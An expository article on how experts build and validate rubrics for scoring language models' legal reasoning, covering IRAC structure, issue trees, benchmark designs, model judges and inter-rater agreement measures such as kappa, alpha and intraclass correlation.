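# Expert rubrics for scoring the legal reasoning of language models, and whether they scale

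## What a legal reasoning rubric is and how agreement on it is measured

A legal reasoning rubric is a written list of criteria, usually with points attached, that a grader uses to score a legal analysis. Law teachers have long marked exams this way. Since about 2025, researchers have widely used rubrics to score large language models, which now draft memos, answer questions from the public and write bar-exam essays. Lawyers want to know whether a model's reasoning is sound as well as whether its result is right. With a rubric, the grader can separately score whether the model identified the legal question, stated the rule correctly and connected it to the facts. Experts write the criteria and often apply them too, and their time is expensive. Many researchers therefore want to know how much of this work a model can take over, and how to tell whether it has done the work well.

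### The parts of a legal answer

In an invented case, a statute lets a consumer who buys goods at home from a trader cancel the purchase within 14 days of delivery. It defines a consumer as someone who buys mainly for private use. Ms Weber, a dentist, buys a vacuum cleaner from a door-to-door salesman. It arrives on 1 March. She uses it in her flat, although the invoice names her dental practice. She cancels on 12 March, and the seller refuses to refund her.

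American law schools teach students to answer in four steps, called IRAC: issue, rule, application, conclusion. The issue is whether Weber may cancel. The rule is the statute with its requirements. Application means matching the facts to those requirements. The salesman trades for a living, the sale took place in Weber's home, and she cancelled eleven days after delivery. She also bought as a consumer, because her use of the machine in the flat outweighs the name on the invoice. The conclusion is that she may cancel.

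German lawyers learn a similar scheme, which Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues (2026) describe in *BenGER*, a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) for German law. The *Obersatz* names the norm under examination, as in "Weber could be entitled to cancel." The *Definition* explains an element of the norm, here what a consumer is. The *Subsumtion* (in English, subsuming the facts under the rule) ties the concrete facts to that element, and the *Ergebnis* states the result. In this opinion style the conclusion comes after the reasoning, whereas a German judgment opens with the result. Nagl and colleagues warn that fluent prose can hide a missing *Subsumtion*, when the writer recites the norm and the facts and then concludes without connecting them.

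Two bad answers to Weber's case show why the result alone is a poor test. One is "Weber may cancel, because anyone may return goods within 14 days", and the other is "A consumer may cancel within 14 days, so Weber may cancel." Both reach the right result, but the first relies on an invented rule that would lead to wrong advice for a client who bought in a shop. The second states nothing false, but it contains no analysis because it skips the only hard question in the case, the invoice. Guha, Nyarko and colleagues (2023) made the same distinction in *LEGALBENCH*, an early benchmark of legal tasks in English, where they checked a model's explanations separately for errors and for any inference from the facts. Lee, On and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics*, give an example from a Korean insurance dispute. Two answers can both predict that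 the court will dismiss the claim, even though only one examines whether the death was an accident with an external cause, as the policy required.

It is less clear how often the quality of the reasoning fails to match the correctness of the result, and this probably depends on the task and on who does the grading. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.4 predict how the European Court of Human Rights would decide 22 free-speech cases. Three senior law students rated how fully the model treated each step of the legal test, on a scale up to 5. Answers that matched the court's decision averaged 4.27, and those that did not averaged 4.20. The correlation between quality and a correct prediction was 0.08, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The model was right about as often as if it had always guessed "violation",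 which would have been correct 77% of the time. However, the sample is small, and most ratings were near the top of the scale, which makes any correlation harder to detect. In *BenGER*, answers with better subsumption (applying the law to the facts) mostly had more correct outcomes too, and right decisions based on flawed subsumption were rare. But a single model gave both scores and was shown the expert's solution, and a grader who has already seen a wrong result may mark the reasoning down as well.

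### The written analysis and the computation behind it

A grader using a rubric scores text, not what happened inside the model. Raina and colleagues separated three things in GPT-5.4's responses: internal reasoning, which OpenAI bills for but does not show; a short summary of that reasoning, which OpenAI's interface may return; and the written assessment that the user reads. The model spent on average between 1,700 and 3,500 tokens (word fragments) per case on internal reasoning, more than on the assessment. Under one of the three prompts, the summary was empty in half of the cases. The graders scored only the assessment and treated the rest like a student's notes during a test or a court's undisclosed deliberations.

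The reasons in the assessment may not be the ones that produced the decision. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews experiments in which researchers planted a hint at the answer in the question. Models often followed the hint without mentioning it in their reasons. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) cites tests in which researchers paraphrased the stated reasoning, cut it short or put errors into it, sometimes without changing the answer. A survey, *Opening the Black Box* (2026), attributes this to the model computing along many paths in parallel, while a line of prose can follow at most one. However, *Legibility is Not Interpretability* also reports findings that stated reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to reach the answer.

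This matters less than it might seem for grading a memo, because the client or the court relies on the memo itself, and its reasons are sound or unsound however the model arrived at them. But a high score is evidence about that memo, and much weaker evidence that the model will decide the next case on the same grounds.

### Kinds of rubric

For Weber's case an expert might write the following.

| The answer … | Points |
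|---|---|
| states that only a consumer may cancel | 2 |
| defines a consumer by mainly private use | 2 |
| weighs the use in the flat against the name on the invoice | 4 |
| finds that 12 March falls within the 14 days | 1 |
| concludes that Weber may cancel | 1 |

The answer with the invented rule earns 1 point out of 10, for its conclusion. The answer without analysis earns 3.

This rubric is *analytic*, because the grader scores the parts separately and adds them up. With a *holistic* rubric, the grader reads the whole answer and gives one grade against a general description, such as "a sound solution with minor gaps". *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) summarises education research as finding that holistic grading is faster but less informative. Lee and colleagues compared the two approaches using ten models from 2025 and earlier as graders,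 including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models agreed with one another more when they checked an answer issue by issue than when they gave it a single score from 0 to 10, even though they could consult the full court judgment for the single score.

The example is also *task-specific*, meaning that it fits only Weber's case. *General* criteria apply to every answer. *BenGER* has ten, including issue identification, quality of subsumption and terminology. Its grader finds the case-specific content in a reference answer, which is a model solution by an expert.

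Each line of the table is meant to be *atomic*, a single proposition that is either true of the answer or not. "States the rule and applies it correctly" would be a *composite* criterion, and a grader who finds the rule right but the application wrong could not correctly mark it true or false. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a survey of rubrics for language models (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), places atomic rubrics at the fine-grained end of a scale that begins with holistic ones. It also distinguishes rubrics for a model's final response from rubrics for the intermediate steps. This distinction is clear in mathematics, where a proof and its numerical answer can be separated. A legal opinion consists of its steps, so a rubric for the final text is largely a rubric for the reasoning.

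Verdicts also differ in form. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), a software framework for grading with rubrics, allows yes-or-no criteria, criteria with ordered levels such as 1 to 5, and criteria with unordered categories. A criterion may also carry negative points, for instance for citing a statute that does not exist. In the simplest case, the final score is the points earned, minus any penalties, divided by the points available.

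### The model judge

A model judge is a language model that scores an answer written by another model or by a student. Researchers often call this "LLM-as-a-judge". In *Magis-Bench* (2026), which uses questions from Brazilian exams for magistrates, the judge receives the question, the official rubric and the answer, but not the name of the model that wrote the answer. It returns a score from 0 to 10 and a brief justification. The *Autorubric* software instead sends a separate request for each criterion, so that a good impression on one does not affect the verdict on the next. The judge replies "met", "unmet" or "cannot assess", and gives a reason.

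Some model judges grade without a rubric. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a review of how free-text legal answers are graded, sorts graders by what they compare the answer with: nothing, a reference answer, general criteria, criteria for the specific task, or another answer.

Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) illustrate the difference in *PLAWBENCH*, a Chinese benchmark of practical legal work. A couple had divorced but went on living together, and the question was who owned some lottery winnings. A judge without a rubric gave one model's answer 76.5 points out of 80, and the same answer received 49 with the expert's rubric. It earned all ten points for its conclusion but lost points elsewhere because it never explained why the couple had divorced, skipped a step on the validity of a receipt, and left out a relevant article of the Civil Code. The benchmark's designers chose this example to make their case,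 so it does not show how large the gap usually is.

### From labels and word overlap to rubrics

Earlier legal benchmarks mostly avoided free-text answers. Guha and colleagues assembled 162 tasks in 2023, of which 112 asked for a choice between two labels, 35 were multiple-choice, and seven asked for an open answer. They included only questions with objectively correct answers and tested the steps of legal reasoning one at a time, though they noted that a law exam requires all the steps together. Closed questions are easy to mark exactly, but they measure a different skill from writing an open answer. Nagl cites an experiment in which help from GPT-4, a model from 2023, raised law students' multiple-choice results by 29 percentile points but did not improve their essay results.

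For longer texts, researchers borrowed measures from work on translation and summarising. ROUGE, one of the best known, counts the words and word sequences that an answer shares with a reference text. It can therefore score a wrong answer above a right one. In Weber's case, suppose the reference reads "Weber bought the machine for her flat and may cancel." The sentence "Weber bought the machine for her practice and may not cancel" contains nine of its ten words but is wrong on both the fact and the law. "Because the purchase was private, the statute lets this buyer withdraw" is right but shares only the word "the". In law a "not" can reverse the outcome, and a sound argument that takes a different route uses different words.

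The data mostly support this. On legal summaries, according to Nagl, experts' scores correlated with ROUGE at only 0.13 to 0.21. In a test on analyses of American case law, the model with the highest ROUGE also produced the most unsupported citations. On German exam cases, however, Nagl and colleagues found that ROUGE correlated at 0.69 with a model judge's scores. METEOR, a similar overlap measure, correlated at about 0.72 with the average of human graders on 45 solutions. They attribute this to German exam answers following a template and citing the same provisions, which makes good answers resemble the reference. Word overlap can therefore separate strong systems from weak ones on formulaic texts, but it gives no reasons for a grade and penalises defensible solutions that depart from the reference.

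Since 2025, the leading legal benchmarks have moved to task-specific rubrics, which experts write or seed and a language model uses to grade answers. Shi and colleagues attached about 12,500 rubric items to 850 questions. *LexRubric* (2026), which covers Chinese legal consultations and exams, has a similar number of rubric items.

### Measuring agreement

There is no answer key for grading a legal essay, so researchers compare graders with one another. Agreement is necessary for the grades to be right, but it isn't sufficient. If the expert who wrote Weber's rubric had forgotten the invoice, two graders could agree on every line of the rubric and both miss the main issue in the case.

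*Percentage agreement* is the share of verdicts on which two graders coincide. It flatters them when one verdict dominates: two people who write "met" on every line without reading will agree all the time. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement, p_o, with the agreement p_e that two graders would reach by chance if each kept their own overall rate of "met":

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

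A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. Suppose two experts judge 100 criteria and agree on 80.

| | Each says "met" 50 times | Each says "met" 80 times |
|---|---|---|
| Both say "met" | 40 | 70 |
| Both say "unmet" | 40 | 10 |
| They disagree | 20 | 20 |
| Agreement by chance | 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50 | 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 |
| Kappa | (0.80 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.60 | (0.80 − 0.68) / 0.32 = 0.375 |

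The counts explain the drop. When one expert says "unmet", the verdict that loses a candidate points, the other agrees 40 times out of 50 in the left column but only 10 times out of 20 in the right column.

Raina and colleagues report an extreme case, in which three annotators judged whether each step of the legal test was present in an answer. Their pairwise agreement was 97%, yet kappa, in a version for several graders, was only 0.14. The researchers call the low figure an artefact of lopsided data, which is reasonable but incomplete. Their numbers also imply that only about 13 of the 720 individual verdicts were "absent", and that the three annotators never all gave that verdict to the same step. The sample therefore shows that the annotators agree when a step is present, but not whether they would agree that one is missing.

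*Krippendorff's alpha* also measures agreement corrected for chance, but it works for any number of graders, and for points as well as labels. It is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, and the researcher chooses how much weight to give each disagreement. Lee and colleagues squared the differences, so a gap of three points counts nine times as much as a gap of one. A common rule of thumb is that alpha should be above 0.67.

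The *intraclass correlation* is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the answers rather than between the graders. Its several versions include one for a single grader's scores and one for the average of several graders. In *BenGER*, where each solution received three blind reviews, it is 0.63 for a single reviewer and 0.84 for the average of three. The average is more reliable because the reviewers' individual quirks partly cancel out, which makes it a steadier standard for testing a model judge than one reviewer's scores.

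*Rank correlation* measures how closely graders agree on the order of scores, regardless of their size. Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau compare two rankings, and Kendall's W compares several. The result depends on what the graders are ranking. For *LexRubric*, Nagl lists a kappa of 0.59 between judge and experts on single criteria and a tau of 0.80 on the ranking of whole models. Errors on single criteria can average out over many answers, so a judge may rank models well and still be unreliable on any one answer.

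A perfect correlation does not mean that the grades are right, either. For example, five exam scripts might be graded on the German scale, which runs from 0 to 18 with a pass mark of 4.

| Script | Professor | Model judge |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 4 |
| B | 3 | 6 |
| C | 6 | 9 |
| D | 9 | 12 |
| E | 12 | 15 |

The judge grades every script three points too high. The correlation and rank correlation are both exactly 1. Even the measures that penalise the shift are high, with an intraclass correlation for absolute agreement of 0.81 and an alpha with squared differences of 0.78, comfortably above the rule of thumb. Yet the professor fails A and B, and the judge fails nobody. Kappa on the pass-or-fail decision is 0 because the judge agrees with the professor on only three of the five scripts, the same number as if it had passed every script without reading it. Nagl remarks that such a shift is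 harmless in a ranking but decisive for pass or fail. Reporting the average error and its direction next to the correlation reveals the shift. Nagl and colleagues do this for their main judge, GPT-5.4-mini. Its correlation with the human average was 0.76, its scores were off by 10.8 points out of 100 on average, and its upward and downward errors almost exactly cancelled.

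## Dividing a legal answer into steps that can be scored

The rubric for Ms Weber's case has five lines, but its author could have divided the answer differently. She could have scored issue, rule, application and conclusion, or underlined the decisive words in a model solution and told the grader to look for them. A grader can only deduct points for a mistake that falls within a step, so how the answer is divided determines which mistakes can lower the score. It also determines how much work an expert has to do for each new case.

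### Issue trees from court judgments

Lawyers usually settle a large question by settling smaller ones. Lee and colleagues followed this practice in building LEGIT, their dataset of 24,406 Korean civil and administrative judgments. They used a language model to help turn each judgment into a tree. The root contains the plaintiff's claim and the court's final order. Each issue below it contains one party's argument and the court's decision to accept or reject it.

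In the insurance dispute mentioned earlier, the claim that the company should pay depends on whether the policy covers the death. The policy covers only sudden, fortuitous and external accidents. Whether the cause was external is a question of fact. The deceased may have choked, or may have collapsed from an existing condition, having fainted after drinking several times before. Issues near the root of the tree depend mostly on law, and those at the bottom on evidence and common sense.

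An answer can earn 10 points. It gets 5 if its final order matches the court's, and otherwise none of those 5. If the tree has N issues below the root, the answer gets 2/N for each issue it raises and another 3/N for each issue it raises and decides as the court did. With c issues covered and k of them correct, the formula is:

score = 5 (if the order is right) + 2c/N + 3k/N

Suppose the tree has six issues. An answer gets the order wrong, raises four of the issues and decides three of those correctly. Its score is 0 + 2 × 4/6 + 3 × 3/6 = 1.33 + 1.50 = 2.83.

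An answer that stated the right order and gave no reasons would score 5. This makes sense for a benchmark whose main task is to predict judgments, but it makes the total a poor measure of reasoning. The issue points, which Lee and colleagues also report separately, are a better one. Giving 5 points for the order also requires that only one order be right, so the researchers left out cases about damages, shares of fault or compensation for pain and suffering, in which Korean judges have discretion. That excludes a good deal of ordinary civil litigation.

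The tree's main advantage is that it shows where an answer went wrong. The answer may fail to identify the sub-issues of an issue (a *decomposition error*) or fail to reason correctly about the facts (a *deduction error*). In the insurance case, EXAONE-3.5-7.8B, a small Korean model, never listed the three conditions of an insured accident, and its analysis did not address the central question. OpenAI's o3 reached the right sub-issue but wrongly concluded from a paramedic's report that the deceased had choked.

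Both kinds of error tend to spread up the tree. For issues directly below the root, Lee and colleagues compared how often models decided correctly with how they had handled the sub-issues. Models did best when they had correctly decided every sub-issue they raised. They did much worse when they had raised none, and worse still when they had got at least one wrong. Finding some of the sub-issues mattered more than finding all of them. Going from under 20% of sub-issues found to 20–40% improved the decision above them at least about as much as going from 20–40% to over 80%.

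The researchers found a correlation between better reasoning and more accurate final orders, but this does not establish that the first causes the second, as they suggest. A hard case could lead a model both to miss sub-issues and to misjudge the result, without either error causing the other. Part of the correlation also follows from how reasoning is scored, because the score measures agreement with the court's decisions on the issues, and those decisions determine its order. This may be one reason the correlation is strong here and nearly absent in the study of human rights cases by Raina and colleagues, whose graders rated how complete the reasoning was.

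Scoring each step is most useful when two answers reach the same wrong result. In another Korean case, a company in debt had paid off one creditor at the expense of the others. Gemini 2.5 Flash and a larger EXAONE model both wrongly concluded that this creditor had to pay the plaintiff directly, so a benchmark that checked only the final order would have given both models zero. But Gemini had identified all three conditions for setting aside such a payment, while EXAONE had identified only one.

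However, the score leaves out some things that matter to a lawyer. For each issue, the grader checks whether the answer mentions it and whether it reaches the court's conclusion. These checks are simple, and Korean lawyers agreed closely when they made them. But an answer that rejects an argument for a bad reason still gets full points for that issue, unless the reason is listed as a separate issue further down. A good point that nobody raised in court earns no points. Citations do not count either, because the researchers found at least 25 Supreme Court decisions that stand for the same rule on debtors' payments, while each judgment cites only one or two of them.

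### Steps in a required order

An issue tree does not specify where in an answer each issue must be addressed, but Shi and colleagues sometimes score the order too. In PLawBench's 750 case-analysis questions, the grader gives separate points for the conclusion, facts, reasoning and statutes, with the most weight on the reasoning. The answer about the lottery winnings got full points for its conclusion, 24 out of 30 for its reasoning, 10 out of 20 for the facts and 5 out of 20 for the statutes.

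Scoring each step separately shows what a model is good at and which steps measure little. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, a model from late 2025, earned 88% of the available points for facts, 60% for reasoning and 49% for statutes. A Qwen model with four billion parameters earned 90% for facts and 45% for reasoning. The question already states the facts, so the facts step largely tests whether a model repeats them, and it hardly separates weak models from strong ones.

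The experts who write a rubric decide whether the reasoning steps must follow a set order. In one copyright case, someone had generated images with AI and accused several companies of copying them. The answer must first address whether copyright protects the images, and then whether the companies infringed it. If these steps are in the wrong order, the answer gets no points for them. But order doesn't matter for the four conditions that Chinese law sets for filing a civil lawsuit: a plaintiff with a direct interest, an identifiable defendant, a specific claim with facts and grounds, and a court with jurisdiction.

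Distinguishing these cases is right, because nobody can infringe copyright in an image that has none. But this dependency between the two questions doesn't settle which one an answer must address first. A lawyer might write that the companies copied nothing, and so leave open whether copyright protects the images. Courts often decide cases this way. The argument is sound and saves work, but it would earn no points for these steps under the rubric. A German opinion and a German judgment also present the same logic in opposite orders. Shi and colleagues tell models to state the conclusion before the reasons, so their order rule applies only within the reasoning.

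The lottery case seems to contain both kinds of order. The couple had divorced so that they could qualify to buy a home while keeping a public rental flat. Step 1 of the rubric is to determine their legal relationship and the property rules that follow from it. Marital property rules would have applied to the winnings if they had still been married, but because they were divorced, the general co-ownership rules applied. A lawyer cannot divide the winnings correctly without settling this first, so the order has a legal reason. Step 3 is to decide whether a receipt is valid, since one of them might be able to contest it for fraud or a serious misunderstanding. That looks like a separate question, which a lawyer could probably answer first without making a mistake.

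A rubric writer can test whether the order of two steps matters by swapping them. If the later step depends on the result of the earlier one, that dependency is part of the reasoning and deserves points. Even then, a criterion can state the dependency directly, for instance "applies the co-ownership rules because the couple had divorced", and the grader can look for it anywhere in the answer. If neither step depends on the other, a grader who withholds points for the order is grading only presentation. Order may still deserve points when the law prescribes a sequence, as when a court must establish its jurisdiction before it decides the merits, or when an exam deliberately tests the conventional structure.

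All models in PLawBench scored lower on questions with ordered steps. The reasoning scores of leading models from 2025, including Gemini and GPT-5, fell by about 6 to 8%, while GPT-4o, an older model, lost only 0.2% from an already low 42. Shi and colleagues conclude that ordered reasoning is harder for models. But they used ordered steps for the more complicated cases, so the drop may come from harder law, the stricter scoring rule for ordered steps, or both. To separate these causes, one would have to grade the same answers twice, with and without that rule.

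### Marked passages in a reference answer

Experts can also leave a reference answer as it is and mark the parts that matter. *GREEKBARBENCH* (Chlapanis, Galanis and colleagues, 2025) uses this approach for 310 questions from the Greek bar exams, in which candidates may consult the statutes. In one question, a dermatologist's assistant burns a patient's face with pure acetic acid from a mislabelled bottle, and the candidate must say who is liable. According to the reference answer, the assistant is liable for her own negligence under Article 914 of the Civil Code, and the dermatologist is liable for his employee under Article 922.

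The experts highlighted the passages in each reference answer that state facts, cite articles or contain analysis, using a different colour for each. Within these passages, they marked the few words that an answer must cover to be correct. In the acid case, those might be the two article numbers and the fact that the dermatologist is responsible for someone else's act. To save the experts' time, the researchers did not ask them to assign points to the passages. The grader checks how far an answer covers them, then scores its facts, cited articles and analysis from 1 to 10 each. The final score is the average of the three.

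This light form of rubric has the advantage of keeping every marked point within its argument. However, two graders can agree on which passages an answer covers and still disagree on whether that deserves a 5 or a 7. The marks also follow a single solution, so an answer that based the dermatologist's liability on his contract with the patient would not match the passages on Article 922, however well it was argued.

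Chlapanis and colleagues tested whether the marked passages make a language model a better judge. They compared the judgments of seven models from 2025 or earlier with those of two Greek lawyers. Their measure, on which 1 is perfect, captures how far a model and the lawyers agree, and with what confidence, on which of two systems writes better answers. With the marked passages, GPT-4.1-mini's score rose from 0.72 to 0.86, GPT-4.1's from 0.81 to 0.86 and Gemini 2.0 Flash's from 0.75 to 0.79. Two models' scores barely changed, while Gemma-3-27B's fell from 0.82 to 0.75 and GPT-4.1-nano's from 0.54 to 0.37.

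The researchers' explanation is that only stronger models benefit from the marks. That fits GPT-4.1-nano, but Gemma was the best of the seven judges without the marks. The lawyers also scored only six systems, so each of these figures rests on few comparisons.

### A fixed test for one court

Trees, ordered steps and marked passages all require new work for each case. Some courts apply the same test to every case of a certain kind, so experts need to define the steps for those cases only once. For example, when someone complains to the European Court of Human Rights about a restriction of free speech, the court asks whether the state interfered with the person's expression, whether the interference had a basis in law, whether it pursued a legitimate aim, and whether it was necessary in a democratic society, which is mostly a question of proportionality.

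In their August 2026 study, Raina and colleagues scored GPT-5.4's answers on these four steps. They used three prompts. One did not mention the steps, one contained an expert's description of them, and one asked the model to first work them out from the court's official guide. The three law students scored 60 answers in total. They saw two answers to the same case side by side, along with the court's own assessment. They noted whether each step was present and rated its completeness from 1 to 5, or 0 if it was missing. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro also scored answers, following the same instructions.

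| Prompt | Steps present (students / models) | Completeness (students / models) |
|---|---|---|
| No description of the steps | 96% / 92% | 3.95 / 3.61 |
| Expert's description | 100% / 100% | 4.45 / 4.13 |
| Steps derived from the official guide | 99% / 99% | 4.22 / 4.00 |

GPT-5.4 can evidently produce the steps of the test without a description of them, so the presence of a step is a weak measure of an answer's quality. The main exception is the basis in law, which the model, when not given a description of the steps, left out of about 10% of answers by the students' count and 18% by the model judges'. Completeness scores differ more between prompts, and the students and model judges ranked the prompts in the same order.

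The researchers describe the answers as complete in structure but shallow in substance. Average ratings around 4 out of 5 do not obviously support this, but one of their examples does. In *Tergek v. Türkiye*, the court accepted a restriction on printouts and photocopies sent to a prisoner because such papers can hide messages from outside, and prison staff could not reasonably check large quantities of them. Published books do not raise the same problem. GPT-5.4 missed this practical point under both prompts the students compared, and each answer got a 2 for the necessity step. Both would have received full marks on a checklist that recorded only whether the step was present.

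The same case shows why scoring steps in isolation can be misleading. With the expert's prompt, the model wrote that the facts "strongly" supported finding the interference unlawful, and then moved on. But an unlawful interference already violates the Convention, so the model should have either found a violation on that ground or accepted that the interference was lawful. The court knew from the parties' submissions that the applicant had never disputed the basis in law, but the model had not received those submissions.

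Students and model judges disagreed about where the answers were weakest. The students saw the biggest problems in the necessity step under all three prompts, while the models rated the legitimate aim lowest under two of them. On completeness, the models' ratings agreed with one another at an alpha of 0.41, but each model's ratings correlated with the students' average at only 0.16 to 0.33. Raina and colleagues therefore warn against replacing human graders with models. The warning is sensible, but the students' ratings are an unreliable standard for testing it. The students' alpha was 0.09, although their ratings were usually within a point of one another. By a rough calculation, even a perfect judge would correlate with the average of three such raters at only about 0.5.

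### Labels for issue, rule, application and conclusion

The most general approach uses the four IRAC labels for every legal question. *Benchmarking Multi-Step Legal Reasoning* (2025) introduced MSLR, a dataset that takes its steps from 1,389 Chinese documents on insider trading, issued between 2005 and 2024 by the securities regulator, the national prosecutor's office and the supreme court. Its designers chose insider trading because these cases combine financial data, exact timing and the intentions of several people with rules from both securities and criminal law. According to an overview by Shi and colleagues, MSLR has 59,771 annotations, about 43 per document, and scores answers by recall, the share of the expected content that an answer contains.

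Such labels let researchers distinguish a model that doesn't know a rule from one that knows it but can't apply it, and compare these failures across fields of law. Researchers can also see when an answer is better than its reasoning. For *Can ChatGPT Perform Reasoning Using the IRAC Method in Analyzing Legal Scenarios* (2023), annotators wrote out the reasoning for 50 scenarios in about seven steps each. The 2023 version of ChatGPT gave reasonable answers but mostly failed to produce correct reasoning that matched the experts'. It did better when the researchers supplied part of the reasoning or broke a complex issue into simpler questions.

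There are seven steps but only four labels, which suggests that a label can cover more than one step. This is especially true of the application, which *Automating IRAC Analysis in Malaysian Contract Law using a Semi-Structured Knowledge Base* (2024) calls the most important and most challenging part. The paper's annotators wrote the application as a series of "if … then" statements. In Weber's case, one statement would be "If Weber uses the machine in her flat, then she bought it mainly for private use", and the next would be "If she bought it mainly for private use, then she is a consumer." When the facts were incomplete, the annotators could make an assumption, but they had to justify it in the step that relied on it.

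Labels don't record how passages connect. An answer about Weber may correctly state who counts as a consumer in a passage labelled "rule" and where she uses the vacuum cleaner in a passage labelled "application", but never relate the two. For this reason, Shi and colleagues object that IRAC-style evaluation mostly captures surface structure. A tree that recorded which statement supports which would help, but such data are scarce. *Mining Legal Arguments in U.S. Corporate Case Law* (2026) lists benchmarks that apply IRAC to patent decisions and tax penalties, among other things, and finds no annotations of this kind for US federal tax opinions. Recall also doesn't penalize an answer for adding wrong or irrelevant points.

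### How small a step should be

Researchers have divided legal answers into pieces of very different sizes. The human rights study has four steps, the median case in LEGIT has seven issues, a case analysis in PLawBench has about 14 rubric items, and MSLR has dozens of annotations per document. A grader can judge a small claim quickly and with little room for taste, but smaller pieces are not necessarily better.

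Some evidence suggests that graders agree more when they judge an answer in small parts. Nagl reports that, outside law, experts agree almost perfectly on yes-or-no criteria written by other experts. He also reviews LeMAJ, a grading method by Enguehard and colleagues that divides answers into small "legal data points". Lawyers' agreement on correctness rose from 0.77 to 0.88 when they used these points. However, LeMAJ divides the answer being graded, while a rubric divides the expected solution. Nagl points out that dividing the answer only organises the checking. Someone still has to decide what a good answer should contain and how much each part is worth.

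But scoring ever smaller items does not always help. Cope and colleagues had GPT-5 grade 205 scripts from four US law-school finals, and its grades came close to the professor's when it used the professor's rubric. The most detailed rubric gave the best agreement, but Nagl reports that asking the model for a separate score on each element did not improve it. It may therefore be enough to give a grader detailed criteria without asking it to score each one. Nagl calls this a hypothesis because it rests on four exams.

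This seems to conflict with LEGIT, where models agreed with one another more when they judged issue by issue than when they gave a single score. But the instructions for the single score described only what a 0, a 3, a 7 and a 10 should look like and did not list the issues an answer should raise, so the better agreement could come from having the list, from giving separate verdicts or from both. LEGIT also measured agreement among models, while Cope and colleagues compared a model with a professor.

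One reason to expect very small items to do harm is that they change the weights, unless the expert corrects for it. In LEGIT, each issue is worth up to 5/N points, where N is the number of issues in the tree, so each issue in a tree of four is worth up to 1.25 points. If someone splits one of them into three, the tree has six issues worth up to 0.83 points each, and the matter that counted for 1.25 points now counts for 2.5, although its legal importance hasn't changed.

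The other reason is that legal reasoning consists largely of connections, which can be lost when an expert splits a step into smaller ones. The rubric for Weber's case gives 4 points to an answer that "weighs the use in the flat against the name on the invoice". An expert might split this line into three items: mentions the flat, mentions the invoice, and decides which matters more. An answer could then meet the first two items by saying "Weber uses the machine in her flat. The invoice names her practice. She may cancel", without weighing one fact against the other.

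Nagl recommends a middle course, with one step for each task the candidate is supposed to do and a few yes-or-no requirements within each step. In Weber's case, the step would be to decide whether she is a consumer. The answer would have to define the term, name both facts and give a reason why one outweighs the other, which a list of facts would not do. So far, the recommendation rests more on argument than on data.

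## Writing the criteria and setting their points

After experts divide an answer into steps, they must decide what a grader should look for in each step and how many points it is worth. *LexRubric*, the Chinese benchmark with 649 questions and 12,337 criteria, documents this work from agreeing on the first standards to repairing faulty rubrics.

### From a question to a rubric

Most of the 649 questions are real requests for legal advice, which the researchers selected from more than 50,000 and reworded where they were unclear. Experts wrote the other 176 in the style of the Chinese judicial exam.

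Before writing any rubrics, the experts agreed on eight standards for common situations in legal answers. These cover urgent deadlines, missing information, differences between jurisdictions, legal documents, lay and professional readers, uncertainty, depth of reasoning, and unethical requests. Under the standard for missing information, for example, an answer should ask for a key fact if the question lacks it. Without such standards, one expert might reward a warning about incomplete facts while another might treat it as padding.

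The experts then took each question in turn. In one, Zeng, who had feelings for a friend, repeatedly sent the friend money over several months. They never agreed on interest or a repayment date. Zeng later sued, claiming the money was a loan, and the friend wants to know how likely Zeng is to win and how to defend the case. An expert first wrote a reference answer, concluding that Zeng will probably not win in full, though the court may order partial repayment, and advising the friend to argue that the two never agreed on a loan. The experts then wrote criteria, including these five.

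| The answer … | Points |
|---|---|
| concludes that Zeng is unlikely to win in full but may get some money back | 6 |
| cites the Supreme People's Court's rule on private lending and explains that transfer records alone do not prove a loan | 7 |
| names at least three facts that help the defendant, such as the lack of a written IOU | 6 |
| treats the money as a loan without questioning this | −8 |
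| advises the defendant to admit the loan in return for lower interest or instalments | −6 |

Writing a reference answer first forces the expert to solve the case before deciding what others must say about it. But the expert may then list only the points in that one solution. Several experts therefore drafted a rubric for each question independently, and the team merged the drafts (the annotation cost about $154,000 in total). If one expert forgets the invoice in Ms Weber's case, another will probably remember it. The researchers do not report comparing the drafts, which would have shown how far experts agree on what matters in a case.

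### Six rules for a criterion

The experts followed six rules. The table applies each of them to an invented criterion for Weber's case.

| A criterion should be … | Bad criterion | Better |
|---|---|---|
| valid: legally correct and unambiguous | "States that the 14 days run from the purchase" | "States that the 14 days run from delivery" |
| relevant to the question | "Explains how a dentist deducts equipment from her taxes" | "Names the invoice as a reason to doubt that Weber bought privately" |
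| free of overlap, in a rubric that is still complete | "Finds that Weber is a consumer" next to "Finds that Weber did not buy as a business" | Keep the first and replace the second with "Finds that the sale took place in Weber's home" |
| atomic | "Defines a consumer and finds that Weber cancelled in time" | Two separate criteria |
| answerable with yes or no | "Discusses the invoice in sufficient depth" | "Gives a reason why the use in the flat outweighs the name on the invoice" |
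| self-contained | "Applies the deadline correctly" | "Finds that 12 March is within 14 days of delivery on 1 March" |

The atomic rule is the hardest to follow, and Shi and colleagues don't try to follow it. Their criteria can contain several requirements, and the grader deducts points for whatever is missing. In the lottery case, one answer argued that the receipt was open to challenge for fraud but did not consider a serious misunderstanding, so it lost some of the points for that step, and the grader had to decide how many. With two atomic criteria, the expert would have decided this in advance for every answer.

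But some of *LexRubric*'s own criteria combine requirements too. The 7-point criterion in Zeng's case requires both a citation and an explanation, and under the instructions, the grader must reject a criterion unless the answer meets every part of it. An answer that explains perfectly why transfer records do not prove a loan, but does not cite the rule, gets none of the 7 points. Two points for the citation and five for the explanation would have been fairer.

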